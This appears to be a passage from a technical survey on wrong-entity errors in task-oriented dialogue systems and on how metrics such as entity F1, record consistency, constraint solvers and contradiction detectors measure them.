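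The list doesn't show how common any of these mistakes are in the in-car dialogues. Wu and colleagues do report a rate for the artificial bookings, where a program can check the replies word for word. When proposing restaurants in order of rating, GLMP with one hop got 96.3% of its replies right, but about one dialogue in four contained at least one wrong reply.

Another weakness of sample replies is that someone chose them. Madotto and colleagues printed several networks' answers to a driver who asks when the tennis match is. The calendar lists the match for Tuesday at 11am.

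| Network | Its answer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, no copying | the lab appointment is on Tuesday at 11am | True, but about another event, which happens to be at the same time |
| Older copying network | the match is at 1pm, with the day missing | 1pm is the time of a meeting with HR |
| Mem2Seq, one hop | a garbled "you're welcome" | No answer |
| Mem2Seq, three hops | the match is on Tuesday at 11am | Nothing |
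| Mem2Seq, six hops | the match is on Monday at 11am | The calendar has no event on Monday |

Wu's thesis reprints this dialogue with a single Mem2Seq reply, the correct one.

The thesis also names "wrong entity copying" as the first of Mem2Seq's two main weaknesses and cites a dialogue about grocery stores as an example. Mem2Seq's reply in that dialogue is clumsy, but its store, distance and traffic report are all correct. The wrong entities come from a network without copying, which offers the driver Chef Chu's at 593 Arrowhead Way. Neither the restaurant nor the address is in the table for that conversation, but a table for another conversation lists them together, and the network had probably learned the pair from its training dialogues. Wu's better evidence for the weakness is Mem2Seq's low entity F1, an automatic score.

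A system can also go wrong after it has found the right records. *Q-TOD* (2022) describes a system that turns the conversation into a short search query, retrieves the best matches from the table, and has a pretrained language model write the reply. In a failure the paper calls a "lemon case", the user wants a moderately priced two-star hotel. The system retrieves two that qualify, both in the north, and a four-star guest house in the east. It correctly replies that two hotels fit, but then asks whether the user would prefer the north or the centre, although none of the three places is in the centre.

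Reading a larger sample can show which mistakes are most common. For *X-RiSAWOZ* (2023), a multilingual collection of dialogues, researchers read 100 faulty turns in each domain. In 27% of the errors, the system had missed something the user only implied, such as the price range of a "luxury diner". The researchers also found wrong, partial, missing and invented entities. They read only turns already known to be faulty, so the 27% is a share of the errors, not an error rate.

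### Counting the correct entities

Madotto, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Knowledge Bases with Parameters for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, had an expert check the entities in the replies. Given the knowledge base, the conversation so far and one reply, the expert counted the entities in the reply that appear in the knowledge base, then counted how many of them were correct for that conversation. The expert was also told to check that the values belonged together. The score is the share of entities that were correct.

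Three of the systems they tested were versions of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. One version never saw the table, another had table entries in its input, and a third had the table trained into its weights. The other systems were:

- **DF-Net**, the network from *Dynamic Fusion Network for Multi-Domain End-to-end Task-Oriented Dialog*
- **KB-Retriever**, the design by Qin and colleagues that selects a row first
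- **DAMD**, a pipeline system trained on annotated dialogues

| Source of the replies | In-car | CamRest | MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-Net | 68.90% | – | 25.53% |
| KB-Retriever | – | 77.33% | – |
| DAMD | – | – | 67.97% |
| GPT-2 without the table | 67.05% | 66.67% | 55.91% |
| GPT-2 with table entries in its input | 81.03% | 70.37% | – |
| GPT-2 with the table in its weights | 85.56% | 83.50% | 73.38% |
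| People | 97.92% | 96.97% | 96.85% |

The count covers only entities that exist in the knowledge base, so these figures measure wrong entities directly and aren't affected by invented values or omissions. In the in-car dialogues, 31.1% of DF-Net's entities were wrong, compared with 2.1% of the entities in the human replies.

The count doesn't separate the kinds of error, so a response that gives the hospital's address and one that gives a distance instead of an address each count as one wrong entity. A mixed-record response such as "Teavana is at 269 Alger Dr" is harder to score because the instructions don't specify whether one of its two values is wrong or both are.

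Some true replies are also hard to score. Qin and colleagues found a human reply that said "It's not rainy today" where the table has "sunny". If the table lists rain for another city, "rainy" is an entity from the wrong record, even though the reply is correct.

#### How far to trust the figures

Only one expert judged the correctness of each reply, so there is no measure of agreement between annotators. A related project, *Don't be Contradicted with Anything! CI-ToD* (2021), suggests that people can agree on such judgements. Its annotators marked whether in-car replies contradicted the table, the user's latest request or the earlier conversation. In the paper's example, a driver asks for a route to Valero and the system offers one to Willows Market "with heavy traffic". The reply ignores the request, changes the subject, and gets the traffic wrong, since the table lists none for Willows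 Market.

When two new annotators relabelled 1,000 of the samples, their agreement with the earlier labels had a kappa of 0.812, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. However, the replies came from human dialogues into which a program or a person had inserted errors, and these may be easier to judge than a real system's errors. The insertions also explain why 52.1% of the samples contradict the table, so that figure is not an error rate for any system. The same researchers had people judge replies from Mem2Seq, GLMP, DF-Net and a fourth system, but published those contradiction rates only as a chart.

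The samples in the 2020 count were small. The expert judged 255 replies from the in-car dataset, 147 from CamRest and 339 from MultiWOZ. Each dataset had five sources of replies, so if the in-car replies were split evenly, each source had about 51. If each reply contained two entities, a score of 69% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

Madotto and colleagues say all their human results are statistically significant, but they don't name the comparisons. Even with so few replies, the 17-point gap between DF-Net and GPT-2 with the table in its weights is unlikely to be due to chance. But chance could easily explain the 4.5-point gap between the two GPT-2 versions that used the table, and DF-Net's 1.9-point lead over GPT-2 without the table.

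#### How a system without the table gets two thirds right

DF-Net reads the table and still did no better than a language model that never saw it. At first sight this makes no sense, because the in-car tables contain random values. Madotto and colleagues suspected that the training and test tables overlap a good deal, and the printed examples support them. Valero is at 200 Alester Ave in both of the in-car tables shown earlier, and in a third from Wu's thesis. Its distance in the three tables is 2, 4 and 5 miles. A network can therefore memorise many of the addresses, but not the distances. (The pairing isn't universal, since yet another example table in the thesis puts Valero at 45 Parker St.)

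GPT-2 can also repeat entities from the conversation. If the driver asks for the address of Valero and the reply begins "Valero is located at", its first entity is correct even if the address that follows is wrong. The instructions don't exclude such repetitions from the count.

Some of the correct entities behind a score of 69% may therefore come from memory or repetition rather than from finding the right cell of the table, so the network's success rate at looking up new facts could be much lower. A fairer test would count only values that are new to the conversation and change from table to table, such as distances and traffic reports.

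#### The low score on MultiWOZ

DF-Net scored 25.53% on MultiWOZ. Madotto and colleagues attribute the low score to errors in booking results, which DF-Net constantly makes because it can't send a request to the booking system. An unknown part of the 74% error rate therefore comes from this missing function, not from the pointer choosing the wrong row. The score alone doesn't show that copying fails when the records are similar hotels and restaurants.

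DAMD is a more informative comparison. A program fills the placeholders in its replies, as in older pipelines, yet only 68% of its entities were correct. Madotto and colleagues take this as a sign that filling placeholders is itself difficult. They used the original authors' program to fill them, so some of the errors may come from that program rather than from DAMD's choice of words.

### From one entity to a whole conversation

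Replies often contain more than one entity, and a driver needs all of them to be right. If errors are independent and each entity is correct with probability $p$, both entities in a reply are correct with probability $p^2$. For DF-Net in the in-car dialogues this is

$$0.689^2 \approx 0.475$$

so more than half of its replies with two entities would contain an error. With three entities, only about a third of the replies would be entirely right. The same calculation for two entities gives 66% for GPT-2 with table entries in its input, 73% for GPT-2 with the table in its weights, and 96% for people.

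Errors are unlikely to be independent, though. A network that misinterprets the request will tend to get both entities wrong together, which leaves more replies with both right. If each entity has the same chance $p$ of being right, the share of replies with both right must be between $2p-1$ and $p$, which for DF-Net is between 38% and 69%.

Unequal difficulty has the opposite effect, lowering the share of replies that get both details right. If the name is right 95% of the time, because the network often only has to repeat it, and the address is right 42.8% of the time, the average is still 68.9%. But with independent errors, only 41% of the replies would have both right. Madotto and colleagues' percentages alone aren't enough to tell which of these effects is stronger. They would also have to publish the expert's counts for each reply.

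A faulty reply doesn't always ruin the conversation. Experts evaluated 130 complete dialogues for *AuGPT* (2021), which builds a dialogue system on a pretrained language model. They found at least one error in 50 of them (38%), but the user and the system usually recovered, and only 17 dialogues (13%) failed.

The system's running record of what the user wants caused more failures than any other component, with 30 errors and 10 failed dialogues. A mistake in that record can make the system look up the wrong kind of place and give a wrong entity, even if every later step works. But the experts sorted errors by the component responsible, so their figures don't show how many replies contained a wrong entity.

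Users also have to notice an error to recover from it. A driver who hears that Valero is located at 4 miles will ask again, but one who hears the hospital's address has no reason to and may count the conversation as a success. In a separate evaluation of AuGPT, users reported a success rate of 82.6%, a figure that doesn't include a check against the database.

### What a rating from 1 to 5 hides

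Wu and colleagues used ratings to compare GLMP with Mem2Seq. They took 200 situations from the in-car test dialogues and asked online workers to rate the appropriateness of each reply. Mem2Seq averaged 3.89, GLMP 4.15 and the human replies 4.6. The workers used this scale, here slightly shortened:

| Rating | Description |
|---|---|
| 5 | Grammar, logic, flow and entities all correct |
| 4 | Flow, logic and grammar correct, slight mistakes in the entities |
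| 3 | Noticeable mistakes in grammar, logic or entities, but acceptable |
| 2 | Poor grammar, logic and entities |
| 1 | Grammar, logic, flow and entities all wrong |

"Valero is located at 899 Ames Ct" has perfect grammar but the wrong address, so it could well get a score of 4. A clumsy sentence with the correct address could get a 3, even though it is far more useful to someone who needs gas.

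An average on this scale can result from almost any rate of wrong entities. If the only faults in GLMP's replies, which averaged 4.15, were slight entity mistakes that each scored 4, then 85% of the replies would contain one. If those mistakes all scored 1 instead, the rate would be 21%. If all the faults were in the grammar, no reply would contain a wrong entity.

Qin and colleagues asked experts to rate correctness, fluency and humanlikeness separately. For the navigation dialogues, they also measured record consistency, the share of multi-entity replies whose entities all come from the same supporting row. An older copying network scored 21.2% for record consistency and 4.14 for correctness, Mem2Seq scored 38.1% and 4.29, and the better version of KB-Retriever scored 72.1% and 4.64.

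The correctness ratings put all five systems in the study in the same order as record consistency did, so they are useful for ranking, but they are a poor guide to the size of the problem. Mem2Seq's rating of 4.29 out of 5 looks respectable, yet more than 60% of its replies with several entities failed the consistency check. This is partly because the ratings also cover replies with one entity or none, which can't fail that check.

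The experts also had limited ways to spot errors. They saw the conversation, the system's reply and the original human reply, but Qin and colleagues don't mention showing them the table. Without the table, an expert can't check a distance that the human reply left out, or tell whether a coffee shop other than the one in the human reply would also have been a good answer.

Ratings of how human a reply sounds are even less informative about facts. Madotto and colleagues had three people rate each reply from 1 to 4. In the in-car dialogues, GPT-2 without the table scored 3.49 and GPT-2 with the table in its weights scored 3.44, although the version without the table had more than twice the share of wrong entities.

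## What automatic scores count and what they miss

It takes an expert a long time to check replies against a table, so most papers on these systems rely on automatic scores. The usual one is *entity F1*, which later researchers adopted from Eric and colleagues. It compares the entities in a system's reply with those in the human reply at the same point in the recorded conversation, without checking either reply against the table.

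### How entity F1 works

The program first picks out the entities in both replies. In the plain-text version that Wu describes, it uses a predefined list of entities. It then computes two numbers:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{entities in both replies}}{\text{entities in the system's reply}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{entities in both replies}}{\text{entities in the human reply}}$$

Entity F1 combines them:

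$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision falls when the system gives an entity that the person didn't, and recall falls when it leaves out one that the person gave.

Suppose a driver with the table of eight places asks where to get coffee, and the human assistant in the recorded conversation answers "Cafe Venetia is at 269 Alger Dr". Teavana would have been an equally good answer.

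| The system's reply | Is it true? | Precision | Recall | Entity F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cafe Venetia is at 269 Alger Dr." | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Cafe Venetia is at 145 Amherst St." | No, that is Teavana's address | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Teavana is at 145 Amherst St." | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mixed-record reply gets half marks for a false statement, while the reply about Teavana gets nothing for a valid answer.

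Extra details also lower the score, even when they are true and useful. "Cafe Venetia is 1 mile away at 269 Alger Dr" scores 0.8 because the person didn't mention the distance. "Cafe Venetia is nearby" scores 0.67 because it leaves out the address, but it still scores higher than the reply with the wrong address.

To score a whole test set, the program uses *micro-averaging*, adding up the counts from all replies before it computes precision and recall. The three replies above share three entities with the human replies, out of six on each side, so together they score 0.5. Replies with more entities carry more weight, so a weather forecast with six values has three times the weight of an address reply with two, and "You're welcome" has none.

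Papers usually also report BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with the human one. It depends even less on whether the facts are right. In Madotto and colleagues' in-car results, GPT-2 without the table scores 15.6, compared with 13.5 for people.

### Why people score only 60.7

Eric and colleagues also measured human performance. They had a second group of online workers write the assistant's replies in the test conversations, and scored these against the original human replies. The second group's entity F1 was 60.7 out of 100 overall, with 64.3 for calendar dialogues, 61.6 for weather and 55.2 for navigation.

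Most of the roughly 39 points missing from the human score must come from choices that differ without being wrong. If one person says "Valero is 2 miles away" and another says "Valero is at 200 Alester Ave", both are right and the score is 0.5. The expert who checked human replies for Madotto and colleagues judged 97.92% of the entities correct. That expert most likely read the replies recorded in the dataset, not those written by the second group of workers, but the second group can hardly have made errors almost twenty times as often.

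Subtracting entity F1 from 100 therefore doesn't give an error rate, for people or for systems.

Eric and colleagues accurately describe the 60.7 as a measure of agreement between workers. They also describe it as an upper limit for systems, but DF-Net reached 62.7, even though the expert found that 31% of its entities were wrong. A network trained on these dialogues can learn which details this group of workers liked to mention, so it can agree with their choices more often than a newcomer would.

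#### Simplified entity forms

The human score also comes from an easier comparison than most later scores do. Before comparing replies, Eric and colleagues replaced each value with a standard form, so that "20 Main Street" became "Pizza My Heart address" and "5pm" became "meeting time". This removes harmless differences in spelling, but it can also hide wrong-record errors. In their calendar with three optometrist appointments, all three times would become "optometrist appointment time", so a reply with the wrong time would count as a match.

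Qin and colleagues point out that these scores aren't directly comparable with scores based on the real values. In their results table, a network with attention but no copying scored 11.9 on real values, whereas Eric and colleagues reported 30.0 for the same kind of network on standard forms. Differences between the two implementations may account for part of that gap, but people would probably still score below 60.7 on real values.

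Scores also depend on what counts as an entity. KB-Retriever scored 58.6 on CamRest in its builders' evaluation. Madotto and colleagues rescored it with a program that counted postcodes but not database commands, and got 55.8.

#### Rankings can change as well

Entity F1 doesn't always put systems in the right order. Eric and colleagues compared their key-value network with a set of hand-written rules. The network had the higher entity F1, 48.0 to 43.8. But when workers rated the two systems' replies in 80 test dialogues for correctness, the rules scored higher, 3.96 out of 5 to the network's 3.70.

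The expert's counts conflict even more strongly with entity F1. On the in-car data, DF-Net has a higher entity F1 than GPT-2 with the table in its weights (62.7 against 59.8), although the expert found more than twice the share of wrong entities in DF-Net's replies. GPT-2 without the table scores 39.1, though its share of correct entities is within two points of DF-Net's. Entity F1 also falls when a reply leaves entities out, while the expert's count does not, which may explain much of the gap between DF-Net and GPT-2 without the table.

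Like the expert's count, entity F1 gives credit for repeating what the driver has just said. *DKAF* also reports *KB entity F1*, which counts just the entities that a system could find only in the table. This score is a better test of looking up facts, but it still compares each reply with a single human reply.

### Counting repeated entities

Ordinary entity F1 treats the entities in a reply as a set, so it counts a repeated value only once. Raghu, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Constraint based Knowledge Base Distillation in End-to-End Task Oriented Dialogs*, noticed that this hides two kinds of fault. In their example, the human assistant asks which of two appointments the driver means, one on the 8th at 11am or one on Wednesday at 11am. The set of entities is {8th, 11am, Wednesday}, which leaves out the second "11am".

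Their *multiset entity F1* counts every occurrence. The human reply then has four entities, and the scores of two faulty replies change:

| The system's reply | Entity F1 | Multiset entity F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "your appointment is on 8th at 11am" | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| "your appointment is on 8th on 8th on 8th and on 8th" | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The stuttering reply has a precision of 1 under the set version, because its only distinct entity is one that the person also gave. The multiset version matches one "8th" and counts the other three as errors, so precision drops to 0.25.

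On the in-car data, the change lowers DF-Net's score the most, from 62.7 to 56.7. Raghu and colleagues' own network, CDNet, stays at 62.9, so its lead over DF-Net grows from 0.2 points to 6.2. GLMP stays at 59.6 and overtakes DF-Net. Scores also fall for two other copying networks, EER (from 59.0 to 55.1) and FG2Seq (from 61.1 to 59.1).

Because the human replies are the same for every system and two of the five networks lose nothing, missing a second "11am" probably matters little in this dataset. Most of DF-Net's loss probably comes from repetition in its replies. GLMP's rule against copying the same item twice in a reply may prevent such a loss here, although GLMP loses 1.4 points on CamRest.

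The correction doesn't help with the coffee example, where no reply repeats an entity. The mixed-record reply still gets 0.5, and the valid answer about Teavana still gets 0.

Raghu and colleagues also had two judges rate how useful the replies of EER, FG2Seq and CDNet were, given the conversation and the table. Within each dataset, the judges put the three networks in the same order as multiset entity F1 did. Between datasets, the scores and the ratings moved in opposite directions:

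| Network | In-car: multiset entity F1 | In-car: usefulness | MultiWOZ: multiset entity F1 | MultiWOZ: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EER | 55.1 | 2.9 | 35.0 | 3.4 |
| FG2Seq | 59.1 | 3.1 | 36.0 | 3.7 |
| CDNet | 62.9 | 3.6 | 38.6 | 3.9 |

All three networks score at least 20 points lower in entity F1 on MultiWOZ than on the in-car data, yet the judges found their MultiWOZ replies more useful. This is probably because a tourist's request often fits several hotels or restaurants, and a system loses points for recommending a different one from the human clerk. A lower entity F1 on MultiWOZ is therefore poor evidence that a system copies more wrong values there.

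### Checking that the entities share a record

Entity F1 doesn't measure whether the entities in a reply come from the same row. The *record consistency* of Qin and colleagues does, because a reply with several entities passes only if they all come from the supporting row. Nobody had labelled the supporting rows, so a program guesses them by counting how many of each row's values appear in the recorded conversation and picking the row with the most. In the gas station conversation, Valero's row has four matches: its name, type, address and traffic report. Teavana's row matches only on the traffic report, because the same road block is near both places.

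The results below are for the navigation dialogues. The DSR network builds an internal summary of what the user wants and uses it to query the table. One version of KB-Retriever learned to select rows by training on the guessed rows, and the other learned to select rows and write replies together.

| System | Record consistency | Entity F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy Net | 21.2% | – |
| Mem2Seq | 38.1% | 20.0 |
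| DSR | 70.3% | 52.0 |
| KB-Retriever, trained on guessed rows | 65.8% | 51.6 |
| KB-Retriever, trained with the reply | 72.1% | 54.5 |

Record consistency ranks the systems in the same order as entity F1 but measures something more specific. It is a reasonable requirement for a navigation system, since 95% of the human replies in the navigation test set needed only one row. In the weather dialogues, 80% did, and most of the exceptions are replies like "It's not rainy today", where the table has a different word.

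Even so, not all the failures are mixed-record responses. KB-Retriever can copy from only one row at a time, which should make mixing rare, yet more than a quarter of its replies fail. In many of those cases, it presumably picked a different row from the one the program inferred. Qin and colleagues also call the measure "consistency recall" without saying whether a reply fails if it gives only one entity where the person gave two. If so, some of the failures are omissions.

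#### Consistent replies about the wrong place

A reply can take all its entities from one row and still be useless. *Don't be Contradicted with Anything! CI-ToD* includes a real example from DF-Net, which answered "mandarin roots is located at 271 springer street" in a conversation about Whole Foods. One of Eric and colleagues' tables lists this address for Mandarin Roots, so the name and address probably belong together, but they don't answer the driver's question.

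The requirement that the row support the conversation is meant to catch such replies, but it depends on the program's single guess at the row for the whole conversation. If a driver asks several questions about Valero and then one about coffee, the guessed row is likely to be Valero's. A reply to the coffee question that repeats Valero's name and address would then pass. "Valero is 2 miles away" would also pass when the driver has asked for the address, because the name and the distance are both in the right row.

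Record consistency, like entity F1, can also penalize a good answer. If the person in the recorded conversation recommended Cafe Venetia, the guessed row is Cafe Venetia's, and the measure counts a true reply about Teavana as inconsistent.

### Checking a conversation with a constraint solver

A program can avoid that weakness by comparing the reply with the table directly. Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini (2026) do this with a constraint solver in *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs*. A constraint solver is a program that finds every way to fill in a set of blanks without breaking a list of rules, as in a sudoku. *Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue Consistency through Constraint Satisfaction* (2024) presented an earlier version of the idea.

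Their example uses a table of three restaurants, all in the city centre:

| Name | Food | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Taberna | Spanish | cheap |
| Espana | Spanish | moderate |
| Beirut | Lebanese | cheap |

The user asks for Spanish food, and the system replies that there are three Spanish restaurants. When the user asks for a cheap one, the system offers Beirut and describes its food as Lebanese.

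To check the conversation, the method turns every table value and every number of restaurants into a blank. It then sets up rules for the blanks from six patterns:

| Pattern | What it requires | A violation with this table |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | A value has the right type for its place in the sentence | "a restaurant serving cheap food in the Spanish" |
| C2 | A value that the conversation refers back to stays the same | The user wants Spanish food and the system offers Lebanese |
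| C3 | Values of one type within a sentence differ from each other | "We have Spanish, Spanish and Lebanese restaurants" |
| C4 | If the system says that nothing matches, no record matches | "There are no Spanish restaurants" |
| C5 | If the system says that something matches, at least one record has all the stated values | "There is a moderately priced Lebanese restaurant" |
| C6 | If the system gives a number of matches, it is the right number | "There are three Spanish restaurants" |

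The solver finds every way to fill the blanks that satisfies all the rules. The actual conversation is consistent if it matches one of them. If it doesn't, the solver finds the closest valid version and reports the differences as errors. Here it would change "three" to "two", "Lebanese" to "Spanish" and "Beirut" to "Taberna".

In the coffee example, C5 would correctly score both replies that entity F1 scores incorrectly. The mixed-record reply would fail because no record contains both Cafe Venetia and 145 Amherst St, while the valid reply would pass because one record contains both Teavana and that address.

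A wrong-record error is harder for these rules to catch. If the driver asks for a gas station and the system answers "Stanford Childrens Health is at 899 Ames Ct", the name and address come from the same record, so the reply satisfies C5. C2 would catch the error if the reply called the place a hospital, but the reply doesn't mention a type, so C2 has nothing to compare.

#### How well the solver finds planted errors

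Labruna and colleagues tested the method on 108 MultiWOZ dialogues, each paired with a small table. They left half of the dialogues unchanged and randomly changed values in the other half so that those dialogues contradicted their tables. The method had to classify each dialogue as consistent or inconsistent with its table, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Where the values came from | How the method checked them | Accuracy |
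|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ's human annotations | Whole conversation at once | 91.6% |
| MultiWOZ's human annotations | One turn at a time | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI | Whole conversation at once | 75.9% |

The drop from 91.6% to 79.0% shows how much accuracy depends on the earlier turns. For example, offering a Lebanese restaurant looks fine unless one knows that the user asked for Spanish food. Accuracy falls further when GPT-4o finds the values, mainly because it extracts some of them wrongly. The last two results differ by only about three dialogues, so they are effectively tied.

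A new system has no human annotations, so 75.9% is the relevant figure in practice. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the mistakes are missed errors or false alarms. Suppose the method is right 75.9% of the time on dialogues both with and without errors, and one dialogue in ten contains an error. It would then flag about 29% of all dialogues, and only about a quarter of those would contain an error. If the system made errors more often, a larger share of the flags would be correct.

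The automatic version also checks only part of the table, because GPT-4o is instructed to keep only areas, types of food and price ranges. It would miss a reply that gave another restaurant's phone number or address, although these are the errors most likely to send someone to the wrong place. Nothing in the solver prevents it from covering these details, but the reported accuracy doesn't show how well that would work.

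While preparing the test, Labruna and colleagues found that annotation errors had made about 10% of the original MultiWOZ dialogues inconsistent, and they removed those dialogues. Such errors can also distort scores that compare a system's replies with human ones. If the recorded human reply gives a wrong value, a system that gives the right one loses points.

### Detectors that learn to spot contradictions

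A trained network can judge replies in place of written rules. CI-ToD provides training examples, with separate labels for contradictions with the request, the conversation and the knowledge base. The knowledge-base contradictions are close to real wrong-entity errors, because a program created them by replacing a value in the reply with another entity from the knowledge base, for example "gas station" with "grocery store".

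The best of eight networks, a pretrained model called BART, got all three labels right for 51.3% of the replies. People scored 93.2%, even though a reply counted as correct only if three experts agreed on it. A detector that never reported a contradiction would score about 35%, the share of replies in the whole dataset that have none.

For contradictions with the table alone, BART's F1 was 0.761 and people's was 0.920. This F1 combines the share of flagged replies that are real contradictions with the share of contradictions that the detector finds. BART's score is less impressive than it looks, because about half of the replies contradict the table, and a detector that flagged every reply would get about 0.69.

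Large tables caused some of BART's mistakes. In one example with a 49-row table, BART predicted a contradiction that wasn't there. Its input limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) can't be the whole problem, because Longformer, which could process 3,000, did worse on contradictions with the table, with an F1 of 0.710. BART also had trouble with requests such as "can I have the address", where it had to use earlier turns to identify the place the driver meant.

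Despite these results, *CI-ToD* proposes using BART to score dialogue systems automatically. Its scores for the replies of four systems correlated with human judgements at 0.9. Four systems are too few to establish much, because a correlation that high would come up about one time in twenty even if the two sets of figures were unrelated.

Later detectors have improved on BART. *MPFToD* (2025) trains separate abilities on dialogues without a table, which are easier to collect. It raised the best result on the benchmark from 56.3% to 61.0%. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency Identification in Task-Oriented Dialogue Through Multi-Agent Collaboration*, connect several language-model agents so that the three kinds of check can inform each other. Their system beat the trained detectors on most measures without any training on the benchmark.

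#### Replies based on a tool's output

Many current assistants get facts by calling a tool, such as a restaurant search, and then write a reply from its output. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for errors made in writing that reply. One error type, *answer mismatch*, is a reply that contradicts a value in the tool's output. Such mismatches make up 14.2% of the faulty replies that four small language models produced on their own.

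The main score measures how well a detector marks the exact words that are wrong. With only instructions, GPT-5.4-mini scored 52.8 on mismatches and Kimi 2.6 scored 56.1. Qwen3.5-2B, a much smaller model, scored 71.8 after training on the benchmark's examples. It scored 92.8 on mismatches when it only had to decide whether the reply was faulty. Ivanov and colleagues didn't test the strongest models of 2026, which may do better without training.

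Training on other kinds of text was a poor substitute. The same small model scored 22.1 on mismatches after training on RAGTruth, a collection of errors in answers based on documents.

The planted mismatches are probably easier to detect than a typical wrong-entity error. Ivanov and colleagues usually created them by changing the value in the tool's output and leaving the reply alone, so the reply's value often no longer appears in the output. A detector can then catch the mismatch by checking whether the value is there. When an assistant gives the hospital's address for the gas station, the address is in the output, so the detector has to identify that it belongs to another record.

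## Experiments that change the knowledge base or the training data

Scores for finished systems show how often they make errors but not why, because two systems usually differ in many ways at once. Some researchers have therefore kept the network the same and changed only the knowledge base or the training dialogues.

### More records in the table

Qin and colleagues ran KB-Retriever on navigation tables with one to five rows and found that record consistency fell as the tables grew. They published the values only as a chart and don't explain how they chose the rows. Part of the fall is inevitable, since a one-row table has no other row to copy from. Still, a table doesn't have to be large to cause errors, since most in-car tables have more than five rows.

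Wan and colleagues tested much larger tables. They took four copying networks and replaced the seven-record MultiWOZ tables, first with all the records from the same domain (all the hotels, for example) and then with the records from all three domains. These are the entity F1 scores:

| Network | 7 records | All records in the domain | All domains | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-Net | 35.1 | 29.5 | 27.3 | 7.8 |
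| EER | 35.6 | 32.8 | 31.9 | 3.7 |
| FG2Seq | 36.5 | 33.8 | 33.7 | 2.8 |
| CDNet | 38.7 | 33.4 | 31.4 | 7.3 |

CDNet ranks first of the four networks with small tables but third with the largest. A ranking based on condensed tables is therefore a poor guide to which network would work best in a real service.

Most of each fall comes from the first step, which adds records of the same kind. The number of records could explain much of this pattern, so it doesn't establish that similar records do more harm than dissimilar ones. The merged table has 223 records. If the three domains are about the same size, the first step multiplies the number of records by about ten and the second by about three. The lead that the right item needs over the others grows with the logarithm of their number, and on that scale the first step accounts for about two thirds of the increase.

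The first column also comes from an earlier paper, while Wan and colleagues produced the other two by running the networks' published code. Differences between the two sets of runs may account for part of the drops.

On CamRest, the tables grow from fewer than two records on average to more than a hundred. EER's score falls by 8.1 points, FG2Seq's by 7.1 and CDNet's by 5.0. The score of Q-TOD, which first retrieves records with a search query, falls by 10.3 points, from 74.2 to 63.9. The high scores on CamRest thus depend partly on its small tables.

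#### A small fall can hide many wrong records

A drop of three to eight points may be more serious than it looks, because another test by Wan and colleagues suggests that entity F1 is not very sensitive to missing records. They gave the same reply generator seven MultiWOZ records, chosen in different ways. It scored 51.5 with each dialogue's own condensed table and 45.6 with records that a keyword search had picked from the merged table, although those records included the right place to suggest only 26% of the time.

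Entity F1 fell by only 5.9 points even though the right record was missing in about three quarters of cases. A generator can still earn points by repeating the area or price range the user asked for. The larger tables may therefore have caused many more wrong-record errors than the falls in entity F1 suggest.

#### Thousands of facts

*Neural Assistant* (Neelakantan, Yavuz and colleagues, 2019) tested knowledge bases as large as the full MultiWOZ database, which has 28,483 triples. Its network has no pointer, so it generates every word from its vocabulary while attending to the triples.

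The table for each reply contained the triples that shared a word with the human reply, about 50 on average, plus enough random triples to reach the chosen size.

| Triples in the table | Entity F1 |
|---|---|
| About 50, all sharing a word with the human reply | 90.9 |
| 100 | 74.0 |
| 2,000 | 65.0 |
| 5,000 | 59.2 |
| 13,000 | 48.0 |
| 28,483 (the whole database) | 42.9 |
| No table | 40.0 |

The scores for small tables are too high because the researchers used the correct reply to choose the triples. About half of the triples in a 100-triple table therefore give clues to the answer, which a real system wouldn't have. As the table grows, these clues get weaker and the number of competing triples rises, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

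With the whole database there is no hint, and the network scores only 2.9 points more than one with no table. The network was trained on tables of 5,000 triples because the whole database didn't fit in memory during training, so its low score may partly reflect the larger table used in testing.

Neelakantan and colleagues also trained the attention weights directly to favour triples that share a word with the reply, similar to how GLMP trains its global pointer. This changed entity F1 by at most 1.2 points at every table size.

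### Restaurants the network has never seen

The bAbI dialogues have an ordinary test set and an extra one in which all the restaurants are new to the network. A reply counts as correct only if it matches the expected reply word for word. Wu and colleagues report the share of correct replies and the share of dialogues with no wrong replies. The table below gives their results for the full booking task.

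| Network | Names | Correct replies | Fully correct dialogues | Prediction if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem2Seq | familiar | 97.9% | 69.6% | 67.7% |
| Mem2Seq | new | 84.5% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| GLMP, one hop | familiar | 99.2% | 88.5% | 86.3% |
| GLMP, one hop | new | 92.0% | 21.7% | 21.6% |

(In their text, Wu and colleagues call the 92.0% a task-completion rate, but their results table shows that it is the share of correct replies.)

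The last column shows why an apparently good score per reply can mean that most conversations contain a mistake. The system speaks 18.4 times in an average dialogue. If each reply is correct with probability 0.92, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are correct is

$$0.92^{18.4} \approx 0.22$$

The predictions are close to the measured shares, so the errors seem to be spread over many dialogues rather than concentrated in a few hard ones. In-car dialogues are much shorter, averaging 2.6 system turns, so at the same rate of correct replies about 80% of them would be free of errors.

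#### Not all of these errors are wrong entities

These percentages count every kind of mistake, including wrong wording. Mem2Seq also makes errors on new names when its memory contains no restaurant records to confuse. This is the case in the first two bAbI tasks, where the system only has to turn the user's wishes into a database query. Mem2Seq gets every reply right with familiar names, but with new ones it gets 94.0% right on the first task and 86.5% on the second. So some of its errors on the full task are probably faulty queries.

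GLMP with one hop has no such trouble with queries, and scores 100% on both tasks even with new names. It scores 92.0% on the full task, below its lowest score on the four separate tasks (95.5%), so new names alone don't explain its errors. The longer conversations of the full task may contribute.

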